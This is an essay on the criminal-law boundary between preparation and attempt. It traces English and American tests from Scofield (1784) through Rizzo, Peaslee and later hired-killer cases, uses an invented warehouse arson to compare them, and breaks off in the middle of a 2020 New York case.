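# Where mere preparation ends and criminal attempt begins

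## What an attempt is and why the law needs a line before it

In criminal law, an attempt is an effort to commit a crime that falls short of the crime itself. Someone who fires at a person and misses has attempted murder. Every mature legal system makes attempts criminal, as Yaffe observes in *Criminal Attempts* (2014). Courts in England and in countries that adopted English law convict people who attempt a crime but acquit those who have only prepared for one, and since 1784 they have looked for a test that separates the two. Proposed tests include the last-act test, the proximity and dangerous proximity tests, the unequivocality test, the American "substantial step" test and the English "more than merely preparatory" test.

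An attempt has two elements, an intention (the mens rea, or state of mind) and some conduct (the actus reus). The American treatise writer Joel Bishop defined it in 1892 as "an intent to do a particular criminal thing, with an act toward it" that falls short of completing it. A federal appeals court still quoted Bishop in 1974 in United States v. Mandujano, a heroin case reprinted in Ristroph's casebook chapter *Inchoate Offenses*. Schulhofer and Kahan use the same two elements in *Attempt* (2002).

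There is no offence of simply "attempt", only attempted murder, attempted theft and so on, as Ireland's Law Reform Commission points out in its 2010 report on unfinished crimes. The prosecution therefore has to name the crime the defendant was trying to commit, which lawyers call the target offence. It normally has to prove that the defendant intended that crime, even where the crime itself requires less than intent. Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990) gives an example from English law. A person who recklessly wounds someone is guilty of wounding, but a person who takes the same reckless risk and hurts nobody is not guilty of attempted wounding.

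Lawyers argue about the details of the mental element, but the dispute over where preparation ends is about conduct. Even if a defendant has confessed to the whole plan, the court must still decide whether they had done enough to be guilty of an attempt. Some related questions are separate: whether a person can attempt the impossible, such as poisoning a rival with what turns out to be sugar; whether an agreement to commit a crime is itself a crime, called conspiracy; and whether abandoning the plan is a defence.

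### Complete and incomplete attempts

Dressler (2018), in *Criminal Attempts*, a section of the American textbook *Understanding Criminal Law*, calls an attempt complete when the person does everything they planned but fails to achieve their goal. For example, they buy a gun, load it, drive to the victim's home, wait, fire and miss. An attempt is incomplete when the person does only some of this before giving up or being stopped by the police. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Introductory Commentary* to its chapter on unfinished crimes says such crimes fail because officials intervene or the defendant miscalculates. Attempts tend to be incomplete when officials intervene and complete when the defendant miscalculates.

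Complete attempts raise the hard question of whether an offender should get a lighter sentence because the victim survived by chance. Duff imagines two women, Pat and Jill, who each shoot at a victim, intending to kill. Jill's victim dies, but Pat's survives by moving at the right moment. Irish judges disagreed about the question in The People (DPP) v Larkin, an attempted murder case that the Law Reform Commission discusses. The trial judge saw no sense in deciding to "avoid a life sentence merely because the accused is a bad shot". The Court of Criminal Appeal thought that the victim's survival should be taken into account, and replaced the life sentence with fifteen years.

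Neither court in Larkin had to ask whether there had been an attempt. Once a person has performed the last act in the plan, there is no further conduct for a court to require. Dressler, in *Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, reports general agreement that an attempt exists by that point at the latest.

The agreement disappears if the police arrest the gunman earlier. They might catch him waiting outside the house, driving there, loading the gun, or buying it. His intention could be the same at each point, but he has done less, and the two-part definition doesn't establish how much he must do to commit an attempt.

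### The seven-step arson

An invented case makes it easier to compare answers. A person acting alone wants to burn down a warehouse that belongs to someone else. The person:

1. decides to burn the warehouse;
2. studies it;
3. buys fuel and matches;
4. stacks the fuel inside;
5. returns that night;
6. strikes a match;
7. puts the flame to the pile.

If the fuel is damp and does not catch after step 7, the crime is a complete attempt. If the warehouse burns, it is arson. If the arrest comes at any earlier step, a court must decide whether the conduct was preparation or attempt.

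Dressler divides an intentional crime into six stages: having the idea, weighing it, deciding to act, preparing, beginning the crime and finishing it. Step 1 of the arson covers all three mental stages, which Anglo-American courts do not punish. Preparation has plainly started by step 3, but the point where it ends and the crime begins is disputed.

The steps also differ in how likely they are to be innocent and in how much time they leave the person to reconsider. Many people look at warehouses and buy fuel for innocent reasons, but very few stack fuel inside someone else's building. The person goes away after step 4 and has some hours to reconsider, but after step 6 has only about as long as a match burns. A test based on the first difference can easily give a different answer from a test based on the second.

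### Reasons for waiting, and reasons for not waiting long

The reasons for punishing attempts do not, on their face, show how early in the lead-up to a crime liability should begin. The Law Reform Commission starts with prevention. It argues that conduct leading up to a harm risks that harm, and that if the courts punished only completed crimes, anyone tempted to commit one would know that a failed attempt would go unpunished. It adds that people suffer a real injury when they learn of an attempt on their lives, and that someone who tried their best to kill is as blameworthy as someone who succeeded.

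An old objection to the point about deterrence is that people who set out to commit a crime expect to succeed, so a penalty for failure should make no difference to them. Dressler's *Punishing Attempts* gives the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's reply that the penalty for attempt can deter a person who expects a successful crime to go undetected but a botched one to lead to arrest. This seems right, though it does not show how often anyone reasons this way.

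Much of this applies well before the flame touches the pile. The person who stacked the fuel this afternoon is already dangerous and arguably blameworthy. Why should the law not convict at step 4, or at step 2?

The law needs a line partly because the criminal law does not punish thoughts. Ristroph describes a recurring worry that crimes like attempt are more or less "thought crimes", and says that courts have struggled to define the necessary conduct partly to avoid punishing thought alone. This principle protects the person at step 1 but does much less for the person at step 2, who has at least done something. Any act would satisfy the principle, so it is a reason to require conduct but only a weak guide to where the line should go.

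A better guide is that people change their minds. Dressler warns that early arrests will catch people whose intentions are still barely formed and who might have turned back on their own. Lawyers call the opportunity to do so a *locus poenitentiae*, a place for repentance. In United States v. Coplon, a 1950 case about classified documents quoted in Mandujano, Judge Learned Hand considered the "neat doctrine" that an attempt begins only when this opportunity has gone. He found that American courts generally did not follow it, since they had convicted many people who were interrupted before the last step they intended. So the chance to repent counts in favour of waiting, but those courts did not treat it as decisive. How much it should count depends on how many people with a plan turn back, which is hard to know because those who abandon a plan early are rarely noticed.

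Early acts are also weak evidence of a criminal purpose. A trip to buy fuel and matches shows almost nothing by itself, so a prosecutor who wants a conviction at step 3 has to find the purpose elsewhere, in a confession, a motive, or the word of an acquaintance. The New York case People v. Rizzo (1927), whose trial record Weisberg reconstructs in *The Story of Rizzo*, shows how unreliable such evidence can be. Police stopped four men who had been driving around the Bronx looking for a payroll carrier to rob. The officers found two loaded revolvers, but most of what the prosecution knew about the plan came from statements at the station house. Charles Rizzo made his statement after police hit him with a blackjack, and he later claimed not to remember making it. Weisberg argues that the law of attempt depends on the rules for searches and interrogations. If those rules let police gather evidence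 of intention easily, prosecutors can make a case out of less conduct.

Early liability also gives the police more discretion, because it makes more ordinary behaviour potentially criminal. Ristroph argues that this discretion leaves room for racial discrimination in enforcement, but notes that there is relatively little data on the role attempt charges play in it.

But police also need to be able to act in time. If liability began only when the flame reached the pile, an officer who seized the match at step 6 would save the warehouse, but the suspect could not be charged with attempt. If the officer waited until the charge was available, the warehouse would probably be lost. Dressler thinks a line this late would make it virtually impossible to prevent crimes.

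### Stopping a person and convicting them

The argument from prevention is weaker than it looks, because it confuses when the police may stop someone with when a court may convict them. In *Punishing Attempts*, Dressler writes that without attempt and similar offences, police officers would lack legal authority to stop crimes before completion. That may be true where the police can arrest someone only once a crime has begun, but it is not true everywhere.

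In England and Wales, Section 24 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, as in force since 2006, lets a constable arrest without a warrant anyone who is about to commit an offence, or whom the constable reasonably suspects of being about to commit one. The constable must also have reasonable grounds for believing that the arrest is necessary for one of several listed reasons, such as preventing damage to property. A constable who meets the arsonist outside the warehouse at step 5, with matches in hand, can therefore make an arrest without first deciding whether step 5 is an attempt.

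The judges in Rizzo also kept the two questions apart. They began their opinion by congratulating the police on "excellent work" in preventing a serious crime. They then said it was "another matter" whether the men had committed one, and Rizzo won the appeal.

There is good reason to let the police act earlier than the courts. A mistaken arrest is serious, but the police can release the person the same day, whereas a mistaken conviction can put someone in prison for years. An officer deciding whether to intervene also has to judge from what they can see at that moment, while a court can take weeks over the evidence.

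A power to intervene still leaves some case for early liability. "About to commit" is itself a test of nearness, and it would be hard to stretch it to someone who bought fuel today for a fire next month. An arrest is also temporary. If the police have nothing to charge the arsonist with, they must eventually release the arsonist, who could then still burn down the warehouse. Early liability allows the state to hold and punish the person afterwards, so its supporters have to show that the person deserves punishment for what they have done so far, not just that someone had to stop them.

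Legislatures can also fill the gap by making a particular kind of preparation a crime of its own. The Law Reform Commission gives the example of having a knife in a public place, and it treats burglary as similar, since a burglar can commit the offence without taking anything. The arsonist may well commit some offence of this kind by entering the warehouse at step 4. A person acquitted of attempt may therefore still have committed another crime.

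### What the wrong consists in, and how to measure progress towards it

Writers on attempt disagree about why it deserves punishment, and the disagreement affects where they want the line. Subjectivists point out that many attempts harm nobody, and conclude that attempts are punished for the intention the conduct reveals. For them an act matters mainly as proof that the intention is real, and a fairly small act may be enough. Objectivists hold that the conduct must itself be dangerous or wrong, or at least alarming to other people, which often puts the line well into the plan. Yaffe sets out what each side has to explain. Subjectivists must explain why punishing attempts is not simply punishing thought, and they usually answer that a resolute intention carried into action differs from an idle wish. Objectivists must explain what is wrong with conduct that did no harm, and they point to the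 risk it created or to how near it came to causing harm. The official commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential American model statute, describes the same division as one between the dangerousness of the conduct and the dangerousness of the person, in a passage that Dressler quotes in *Model Penal Code*.

These views favor an earlier or later line, but they don't determine exactly where it falls. An objectivist who counts public alarm as a harm could convict the arsonist earlier than one who requires physical danger. A subjectivist who doubts that people stick to their plans could require a good deal of conduct before being convinced of the intention.

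To reach a verdict from a theory, a court needs a way to measure how far the person had got. Dressler divides the tests into those that look at how much remained to be done and those that look at how much the person had already done. The last-act and proximity tests belong to the first group, and the unequivocality and substantial step tests to the second. The choice matters because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how far the person had got. By the end of step 4, the arsonist has studied the building, made the purchase and stacked fuel inside. The arsonist still has to return, strike a match and light the fire, and might stay at home during the several hours in between. Someone could reasonably think this early because of what remains, or late because of what has been done.

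Weisberg suggests that the line between preparation and attempt combines several separate questions. One is how near in time or place the person must come to the final act before they threaten the public. Another is how likely the crime would have been if nobody had interrupted. A third is how much the person must do to back up the other evidence of their intention. The first two questions concern the crime that might have followed, and the third concerns what the person had already done.

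Dressler finds that most American states do not rely on just one of these tests, and that judges are more willing to find an attempt when the harm is close, the crime is grave, or the proof of intention is strong. This makes results hard to predict. One court that Dressler quotes in *Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts* conceded that the line was really "a murky 'twilight zone.'"

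## The last act and proximity in English common law, 1784 to 1978

The general crime of attempt in English law began with a failed arson, Rex v Scofield (1784). The prosecution alleged that the defendant had left a lighted candle among combustible material in a house, meaning to burn it down, but did not claim that the house had burned. As Schulhofer and Kahan recount, the court held that the prosecution could charge this as a misdemeanour. Lord Mansfield, who gave the judgment, accepted that the law does not punish a bare intention. But he said that once a person has acted, a court can judge the act by the intention behind it, and an otherwise innocent act becomes criminal. The intended crime did not have to be completed. He gave the example of someone who lights a trail of gunpowder leading to a house and fails only because of an accident or because somebody else steps in.

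Before 1784, courts punished failed crimes only occasionally. *§ 27.02 General Principles*, an American textbook section, quotes a remark that in this earlier period "a miss was as good as a mile". Schulhofer and Kahan mention scattered convictions going back to the fourteenth century, usually in cases where serious harm had happened anyway. The Star Chamber, a royal court that Parliament abolished in 1641, punished attempted coining and attempted duelling, apparently without any general theory of attempt. There was less need for one because judges could make a dangerous person pledge good behaviour.

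Mansfield's principle does not separate preparation from attempt. Read literally, it would cover a person who buys a candle intending to burn a house, because buying a candle is an act and the intention is criminal. Mansfield did not need to draw the line in Scofield, where the candle was already burning and the defendant had nothing left to do. In 1801, the judges in Rex v Higgins used even broader language, declaring criminal all such "acts or attempts as tend to the prejudice of the community", which left later courts to find a limit.

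### The underweight loaves

Eagleton was a baker with a contract to supply loaves to the poor of a parish. According to the summary of the contract in *Regina v John Eagleton (No 2)*, each loaf had to weigh three and a half pounds, and the parish guardians, who ran poor relief, would pay him at an agreed rate. He delivered lighter loaves and obtained credit for full ones from the relieving officer, who kept the account. Casebriefs' *Regina v. Eagleton* notes that the parish discovered the short weight before it made the first payment. Eagleton had therefore obtained no money, but the judges held that he had attempted to obtain it by false pretences.

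Baron Parke reasoned in *Regina v Eagleton* (1855) that acts "remotely leading towards" an offence are not attempts, but acts "immediately connected with it" are. If Eagleton, the baker, had needed to take any further step to get paid, obtaining the credit would not have been "sufficiently proximate" to obtaining the money. But obtaining the credit was "the last act, depending on himself", so it was an attempt.

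The words "depending on himself" are needed because in a fraud the victim performs the last act by handing over the money. Lord Reid made this point in the House of Lords in *Haughton v Smith* (1973) when he discussed Hensler, who in 1870 tried to get money by sending a letter containing lies to someone who was not deceived. Hensler was guilty of an attempt because he had done everything he could.

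Parke's judgment contains two tests. The general rule is a proximity test, under which a court asks whether the conduct was close enough to the crime. His remark about "any further step" sounds like a last-act test, under which nothing before the defendant's last act counts as an attempt. He may have meant the remark only for this fraud, and thought that credit would be too remote from payment if the baker still had to send in a bill. The judges didn't have to say which they meant, because Eagleton was guilty on either reading.

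### A match, a dose of poison and a staged robbery

Four years later, in R v Taylor (1859), the last-act and proximity tests led to different results. Taylor knelt beside a haystack and struck a match, then noticed that people were watching him, blew it out and left. Chief Baron Pollock told the jury that this was enough for an attempt if Taylor had intended to burn the stack and would have done so without the interruption. The decisive act was lighting the match within reach of the stack. If Eagleton had laid down a strict last-act test, Taylor should have been acquitted, because he still had to put the flame to the stack.

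Poisoning raised the same difficulty. In Rex v White (1910), a man put cyanide in his mother's drink, but too little to kill her. If he thought the dose was fatal, he had done his last act and miscalculated. But he might have been planning to kill her slowly with repeated doses, in which case the first was far from the last. The Court of Criminal Appeal said he would be guilty of attempted murder even in that case, because he had completed one of a series of acts meant to kill.

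The clearest example of an acquittal is the case of Robinson, an Oldham jeweller who had lost money because of the war and had insured his stock at Lloyd's. The Times Law Reports account of *Rex v. Robinson* (1915) describes how he hid his jewels, staged a robbery and shouted for help. A police sergeant broke in and found him partly tied up. Robinson said that robbers had taken jewellery worth £1,500, but the police doubted his story and found the jewellery when they searched the shop. A court sentenced him to six months for attempting to obtain money by false pretences, and he appealed.

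Robinson's lawyer argued that he had only prepared the fraud, since he still had to get a claim form from Lloyd's, fill it in and satisfy the insurers with his answers. The prosecution relied on the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who defined an attempt as an intentional act "forming part of a series of acts" that would amount to the crime if nobody interrupted it. The staged robbery was part of such a series, but prosecuting counsel admitted he was asking the court to go further than any earlier case.

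The court quashed the conviction. Lord Reading, the Lord Chief Justice, said that Robinson had been preparing evidence for a false claim, and that nothing he did had reached the underwriters. Robinson could have been convicted if he had taken any step to communicate with them to claim the money. The last-act test would have required more, because a jeweller who had just written to Lloyd's would still have had the form to complete. Lord Reading quoted Parke's rule about remote and immediate acts as the governing principle, but the report of his judgment does not include Parke's remarks about the last act.

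Lord Reading contrasted Robinson with Button, whose case he thought was easy. Button had entered a race in 1900 under the name of a slower man to get a longer start. He won, and although the organisers found him out before he asked for his prize, he was guilty of an attempt. Both men had finished their deception and neither had asked for what he wanted, but Button had deceived the people who would give him the prize, while Robinson had deceived only a policeman. That is a sensible way to distinguish two frauds, but it does not help with arson or murder, where the offender need not deceive anyone.

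### Lord Diplock's Rubicon

John Stonehouse, a British Member of Parliament and former minister, had insured his life for his wife's benefit. On 20 November 1974 he faked his own drowning off Miami. His wife knew nothing of the plan, and the police found him alive in Australia the next month, before she had claimed on the policies. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Stonehouse* (decided in 1977 and reported in 1978), the House of Lords upheld his conviction for attempting to obtain the insurance money by deception.

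Lord Diplock regarded taking out the policies as mere preparation and the disappearance as the decisive step. He said that by 20 November Stonehouse had done every physical act in his power that his wife would need to get the money, in a passage quoted by Sydney Criminal Lawyers in *The Law on Attempts to Commit Offences in New South Wales*. In his words, that was the day Stonehouse "crossed his Rubicon and burnt his boats". Julius Caesar committed himself to civil war when he led his army across the river Rubicon in 49 BC.

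Like Robinson, Stonehouse staged an event and made no claim. Parke's phrase "depending on himself" explains why only Stonehouse was guilty. Robinson would have had to claim the money himself, whereas Stonehouse's plan left that to his wife. It is a little odd that a fraudster can become guilty sooner by leaving the final step to an innocent person.

The Rubicon image also combines two different ideas, having nothing left to do and being unable to turn back. Stonehouse could have turned back by telephoning his wife on 21 November, which would have ended the fraud. Lord Diplock also accepted that Stonehouse still had to avoid detection, which depended on his own conduct every day. On the other hand, someone who has several steps left may be determined to take them. A court that looks for a point of no return may therefore choose a different moment from one that looks for the last act.

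### For and against waiting for the last act

The usual objection to a strict last-act test is that liability begins too late for the police to intervene. Schulhofer and Kahan describe a gunman who follows his victim, draws and takes careful aim. Under the test, he has not attempted murder because he has not pulled the trigger. They think that no modern court would insist on the test. In Haughton v Smith, the Lord Chief Justice gave the example of a burglar disturbed by police while trying to force a window, and thought that a charge of attempt would generally be proper. That charge would fail under a strict last-act test. England's current power to arrest someone who is about to commit an offence weakens this objection but does not remove it.

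Slow poisoning is a more awkward case for the test because the problem it raises doesn't depend on police powers. If a plan requires ten doses, a court applying the test would have to treat the first nine as preparation for murder, even though the victim had swallowed them. Giving poison is often a serious crime of its own, and a defender of the test could point to that, but this answer gives up the claim that trying to kill begins with the last act.

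The best argument for the test is that it preserves the chance to repent right up to the last act. Jacobs (2011), in *Crossing the Line into Crime*, argues that the law should treat people as capable of deciding for themselves. He also points out that conviction carries a stigma, which a person who would have turned back does not deserve. Schulhofer and Kahan add that drawing the line late gives people a reason to turn back, though this incentive works only if they know roughly where the line is, and it seems doubtful that many do.

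A legislature can also meet this concern by placing the line early and giving a defence to anyone who voluntarily abandons the plan, which is the solution Schulhofer and Kahan prefer. The common law, as Lord Hailsham stated it in Haughton v Smith, had no such defence. He said that an attacker who stops immediately before completing a rape is still guilty of attempted rape, and that a change of mind helps only someone who has not yet reached the stage of an attempt. Jacobs describes the same position in New Zealand, where the proximity requirement has to protect people who abandon their plans, as a defence of abandonment does elsewhere. The case for a late line is stronger where the law has no such defence.

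Even so, the last-act test is a crude way to reward second thoughts, because it ignores why a person stopped. Taylor blew out his match because people were watching, and the test would have acquitted him along with a man who stopped out of shame. Some philosophers have since defended versions of the test on other grounds, mainly how much control a person keeps over the outcome.

### Why proximity gave no measure

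Since English judges refused to require the last act, they had to rely on Parke's other rule. It required the conduct to be close to the crime, but did not specify whether to measure closeness by time, distance, the number of steps left or the likelihood of success. Stephen's definition did not help. In Davey v Lee, a case that Lord Hailsham quoted, Lord Parker adopted it as a general statement but conceded that it does not define "the point of time at which the series of acts begins", which was the only point in dispute in a case like Robinson.

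Lord Reid went further and called the language of proximate and remote acts "hardly illuminating". He thought no useful wording could fit the variety of possible cases, any attempt at a definition "would do more harm than good", and courts should rely on common sense. He was probably right that no phrase will settle every case, but a test can still be useful if courts can use it to identify which facts to look at, and they could not use proximity even for that. In America, Oliver Wendell Holmes tried to supply a measure by asking how grave and how probable the harm was.

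Briggs's *Criminal Attempts* (2018) compares two robbery cases with opposite outcomes from countries that inherited the English rule. In Henderson v The King (1948), three men drove towards a Canadian bank they planned to rob, saw a police car nearby and drove off. A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that they were guilty of an attempt because they had come within sight of the bank. In R v Wilcox (1982), men in New Zealand bought balaclavas and air rifles, loaded the rifles and set out for a post office about three miles away. The police stopped their car with a mile to go. New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that this was not an attempt because the men had only been getting into position, and it approved the reasoning of a judge who had dissented in Henderson. The court called the facts of Henderson "rather stronger", but nothing in the word "proximate" explains why the last mile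 should matter so much. In 2010 the same court decided that Wilcox had been wrongly decided on its facts.

The law lords in Stonehouse also disagreed about who should decide whether an act was proximate enough to be an attempt. The trial judge had told the jury that if Stonehouse had faked his death intending that someone should claim the money, this was in law an attempt. Lords Salmon, Edmund-Davies and Keith held that he should have left the question to the jury, while Lord Diplock and Viscount Dilhorne disagreed. The conviction stood anyway, because Lord Salmon thought the answer "as plain as a pikestaff" and no reasonable jury could have acquitted. The majority had a good argument, since juries normally apply the law to the facts. But juries give no reasons, so their verdicts could not develop a clearer rule. New Zealand's Crimes Act 1961 instead makes remoteness a question of law.

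Lawyers kept proposing alternatives. *A Treatise on the Law of Criminal Attempt* (Meehan, 1983) discusses about twenty approaches to the conduct element, including a "penultimate act" test and a "common sense" test. In England, Parliament replaced the common law of attempt with the Criminal Attempts Act 1981.

### Both tests applied to the arson

Under the last-act test, the person who plans to burn the warehouse is guilty of an attempt only at step 7, when they put the flame to the pile. Someone arrested at step 6, with the match already burning, is not guilty of an attempt.

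Under the proximity test, step 6 is enough for an attempt, because it is almost exactly what Taylor did. Steps 2 and 3, studying the building and buying fuel and matches, are too remote. Step 4 is harder to classify, because the person who stacks the fuel is as near to the target as possible but still several hours from the fire. Robinson suggests that this is still preparation, since the defendant there had also set everything up and left the decisive step for later. At step 5, the return at night, a court that followed Wilcox might say that the person was only getting into position, but one that followed Henderson might convict.

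The last-act test does not always place the attempt later than other tests do. Suppose that at step 4 the person stands a lighted candle in the pile and goes home, some hours before the flame will reach the fuel. This is close to what the prosecution alleged in Scofield. The person has nothing left to do, so the attempt is complete that afternoon, although they still have time to go back and blow the candle out.

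## Dangerous proximity in American courts since 1897

English judges never settled how to measure the distance between an act and a crime. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who sat on the highest court of Massachusetts until he joined the United States Supreme Court in 1902, proposed measuring it by danger. Lawyers now state his test with three factors. The case for calling conduct an attempt is stronger when the intended harm is more serious, when that harm is more likely to be completed, and when the conduct comes closer to completing it. The factors have no fixed weights, so the judge must decide a question of degree.

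The test follows from Holmes's view of why courts consider intentions. In *Commonwealth v. Hamel* (2001), the appeal judge Kaplan explains that Holmes wanted the criminal law to judge people by external standards and not by how sinful they were. Attempt was an awkward crime for him, because nobody can attempt a crime without intending it. He resolved this by arguing that intention matters because a person who means to do harm is more likely to do it. Intention is therefore one part of the danger, and the person's conduct must create the rest.

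### Poison on a moustache cup

In 1897 Massachusetts prosecutors accused a man named Kennedy of trying to murder Albert Learoyd, whose wife he was said to love. They alleged that he had stuck a rat poison called Rough on Rats to the underside of the bar across Learoyd's moustache cup. The plan depended on Learoyd filling the empty cup and drinking from it, but Kennedy had nothing left to do, so the charge would have met even a strict test requiring the defendant's last act. The charge was weak because prosecutors did not explain why Kennedy expected Learoyd to use the cup, or allege that there was enough poison to kill.

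In *Com. v. Kennedy*, Holmes held that the charge was valid. He reasoned that because the law aims to "prevent certain external results", an act must come "pretty near" to the result to count as an attempt. He added that the required nearness can vary. Liability for attempted poisoning could justifiably begin further from completion than liability for lighter crimes, given the gravity of the crime, the uncertainty of the result, the seriousness of the fear it causes and the harm that even a weak dose can do. Gravity entered the test as an aside, since Holmes immediately said that the case did not depend on this point.

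Holmes counted uncertainty as a reason for earlier liability, which is odd because in later opinions he relied on the crime being probable. He may have meant that nobody can predict what a dose of poison will do, and that a poisoner should not benefit from the doubt.

Apprehension, the fear a crime arouses, is a more troubling factor. Holmes noted that courts had punished acts further from completion when a crime was "greatly feared". One of his examples was an Alabama case about a man who pursued someone with intent to commit rape, and Holmes's description mentions that the man was Black. If courts draw the line between preparation and attempt according to public fear, public prejudice can affect where they draw it.

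### A candle six feet from the turpentine

*Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901) concerned an arson much like the warehouse example. Lincoln Peaslee, a carriage painter in Beverly Farms, Massachusetts, was in debt and had insured his goods for much more than they were worth. In July 1899 he took his wife and child to Maine and prepared his varnish room to burn, standing a block of wood in a pan of turpentine and surrounding it with wood shavings, boxes and open cans of turpentine. Someone still had to take a candle from a shelf about six feet away, put it on the block and light it. The candle would burn down to the turpentine in three or four hours.

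Peaslee offered his employee Clark $25, and then $50, to light the candle, but Clark refused. That evening the two men drove towards the building. A quarter of a mile away, Peaslee said he had changed his mind and turned the horse round. Clark went to the city marshal the next day.

Holmes wrote that if Peaslee had lit the candle and the police had put it out, he would plainly have attempted arson. A person who still has something left to do may change their mind and, strictly speaking, has not yet made an attempt. But Holmes added that "some preparations may amount to an attempt" and that this is "a question of degree". When the preparation comes very near to the crime, the intention to finish makes the crime so probable that the person is guilty, even though finishing would take "a further exertion of the will".

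The court still set aside the guilty verdict. The indictment mentioned the turpentine, the shavings and the candle but not the offer to Clark. Holmes thought that collecting materials without a present intention to light them was "too remote". If Peaslee had meant to set the fire himself, the prosecution had to show that he intended to do so without much delay, at a time and place where he could. If he had meant Clark to set it, the prosecution had to include the offer in the charge. Holmes had no doubt that a better indictment could have led to a conviction, but he did not decide whether the crime would have been attempt or solicitation, which is asking someone else to commit a crime.

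Peaslee had turned back, but Holmes still thought he might be guilty. A defendant's chance to repent was a reason to doubt that the crime was probable, but it did not protect him once his conduct had come near enough to completing the crime.

### From the Hyde dissent to Coplon's handbag

The test gets its name from Holmes's dissent in Hyde v. United States (1912), a conspiracy case in which he contrasted conspiracy with attempt. In the passage Kaplan quotes, Holmes said an attempt in the strictest sense is an act expected to cause the harm by the forces of nature. He said courts also treat conduct that requires a further act as an attempt if it comes so near to the result that, together with the intention, "the danger is very great". He called this nearness a "dangerous proximity to success".

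Judge Learned Hand adopted the passage from Peaslee in Coplon (1950), and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Dangerous Proximity Test*, an archived guidance page, uses his quotation to state the test. Agents had arrested Coplon with classified documents in her handbag before she could pass them to a foreign citizen. She argued that she had only been preparing. Hand replied that the jury could find she meant to hand over the packet that night, as soon as both of them thought it safe. No further preparation was necessary, and requiring the handover itself would have meant returning to the last-act test.

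### Four men looking for Charles Rao

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, applied the test much more strictly in Rizzo (1927). Weisberg reconstructs the events from the trial record. Charles Rizzo, 23, was the son of a partner in the United Lathing Company. On the night of 13 January he played cards with Anthony Dorio, Thomas Milo and John Thomasello. According to the other three, he suggested robbing Charles Rao, who carried wages from the bank to the company's building sites. Rizzo said at trial that he only wanted some back pay.

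The next morning they set out in a stolen car with changed number plates. Milo and Thomasello had loaded revolvers, and Rizzo's job was to point out Rao. They drove to several sites without finding anyone carrying a payroll, then to the bank, where Rizzo asked a clerk whether Rao had collected the money. He had not. Two police officers became suspicious of the car and followed it for a couple of miles. When it stopped at a site on 180th Street, Rizzo jumped out and ran into the unfinished building, and the police arrested all four men shortly before Rao arrived.

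The trial judge told the jurors to convict if they found that the men had planned the robbery, armed themselves and gone looking for the victim, and would have robbed him if the police had not stepped in. Weisberg observes that, under this instruction, jurors who believed the confessions could hardly avoid convicting. The judge sentenced Milo to 25 years, Thomasello to 10 to 20, and Rizzo and Dorio to seven and a half to 15 each. Only Rizzo appealed. He lost in the intermediate court, where two judges dissented, then won unanimously in the Court of Appeals.

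New York's statute defined an attempt as an act "tending but failing" to bring about a crime. Judge Crane, in an opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Class 14 (Mar 6): Attempted Crimes*, pointed out that getting a car and searching the streets also tended towards a robbery, so the word could not settle the case. He limited the word to acts so near the crime that "in all reasonable probability" it would have happened "but for timely interference", and he quoted Holmes's phrase from Hyde. The four men had not come that near, because they had not found Rao and apparently nobody had drawn the money from the bank. Crane compared them to burglars searching the streets for a building they cannot find.

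The other three men were still in prison. The court said that they were no guiltier than Rizzo but that it could not free them because they had not appealed. It suggested that the district attorney approach the governor. Governor Al Smith pardoned them in January 1928.

Weisberg complains that the court never explained why nearness should be the rule. Crane also stated the rule in terms of probability but relied mostly on Rao's absence. The prosecution had argued that the men would have waited for Rao if the police had left them alone, which was a strong argument because Rao soon appeared. The missing payroll better supports the result. Two armed men might well have held up Rao that afternoon, but if he had not been to the bank, they could not have taken the wages they were after.

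Massachusetts reached a similar result in Commonwealth v. Ortiz (1990), which Kaplan describes. Two brothers with a loaded gun drove around looking for an enemy and did not find him, and the court held that this was not an attempt.

### Rival formulas and the "slight acts" rule

Dangerous proximity was one of several tests in use. In Mandujano, the 1974 heroin case, the federal court listed them in a footnote before adopting the substantial step test. The list, which Weisberg repeats, includes dangerous proximity, unequivocality, and four less familiar tests. The results for the warehouse arson are estimates because courts have defined these tests only loosely.

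| Test | When an attempt begins | Warehouse arson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical proximity | The conduct leads directly to the crime or begins it | Step 5 or 6 |
| Indispensable element | The person has control of everything the crime requires | Step 3 or 4 |
| Probable desistance | The person would ordinarily have gone on to finish unless someone else stopped them | Perhaps step 5 |
| Abnormal step | The person has passed the point where an ordinary citizen would think better of it | Step 4 |

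The indispensable element test explains Rizzo well, since the men lacked a victim. It works less well for a plan that requires only common objects, because a person may own everything necessary before they have done anything towards the crime. The probable desistance test requires a court to know how often people at a given stage turn back, and hardly anyone has evidence of that. The abnormal step test is hard to apply to a crime like arson, because ordinary citizens don't plan arson at all, so it is hard to say at which step one of them would stop.

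Some courts required much less conduct when the intention was clear. In Stokes v. State (1908), a Mississippi case that the prosecution cited in Rizzo, Stokes had armed himself and gone out to kill someone named Lane, but Lane did not come the way he expected. The court held Stokes guilty because once a criminal design is "clearly shown, slight acts done in furtherance" of it are enough. It also asked why citizens should have to risk their lives until the last moment before the law protects them. Under this rule, Rizzo would probably have lost his appeal.

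California has the best-known modern version. In People v. Superior Court (Decker), decided by the state's Supreme Court in 2007, a man had paid $5,000 to an undercover detective he believed was a hired killer, as a down payment for his sister's murder. The court held that the payment could support a charge of attempted murder. Strong proof of intention can therefore make up for a lack of progress toward the crime. The risk is that juries will sometimes believe weak proof of intention, such as the statement that police took from Rizzo after hitting him with a blackjack.

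### Hired killers who were never going to kill

Courts that use dangerous proximity have treated similar plots as preparation. In Hamel, a prisoner asked two undercover officers to kill his wife's former husband and members of his own family. He offered them a marijuana field, described the victims' habits and drew plans of his parents' house. A jury convicted him of attempted murder, but Kaplan's court reversed the attempt convictions because neither he nor the officers had done anything close to a killing. It left his solicitation convictions in place.

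A New York court reached the same result in 2020. In May 2016, Benito Lendof-Gonzalez, who was in the Niagara County Jail on domestic violence charges, passed notes to the man in the next cell, offering him a house to kill Lendof-Gonzalez's wife and mother-in-law with drugs. Over the following days he supplied an address, a time, the location of the keys and a draft suicide note. The man went to the authorities. After his release, he used an agreed code to pretend that he had carried out the murders, and Lendof-Gonzalez answered that he was "happy now".

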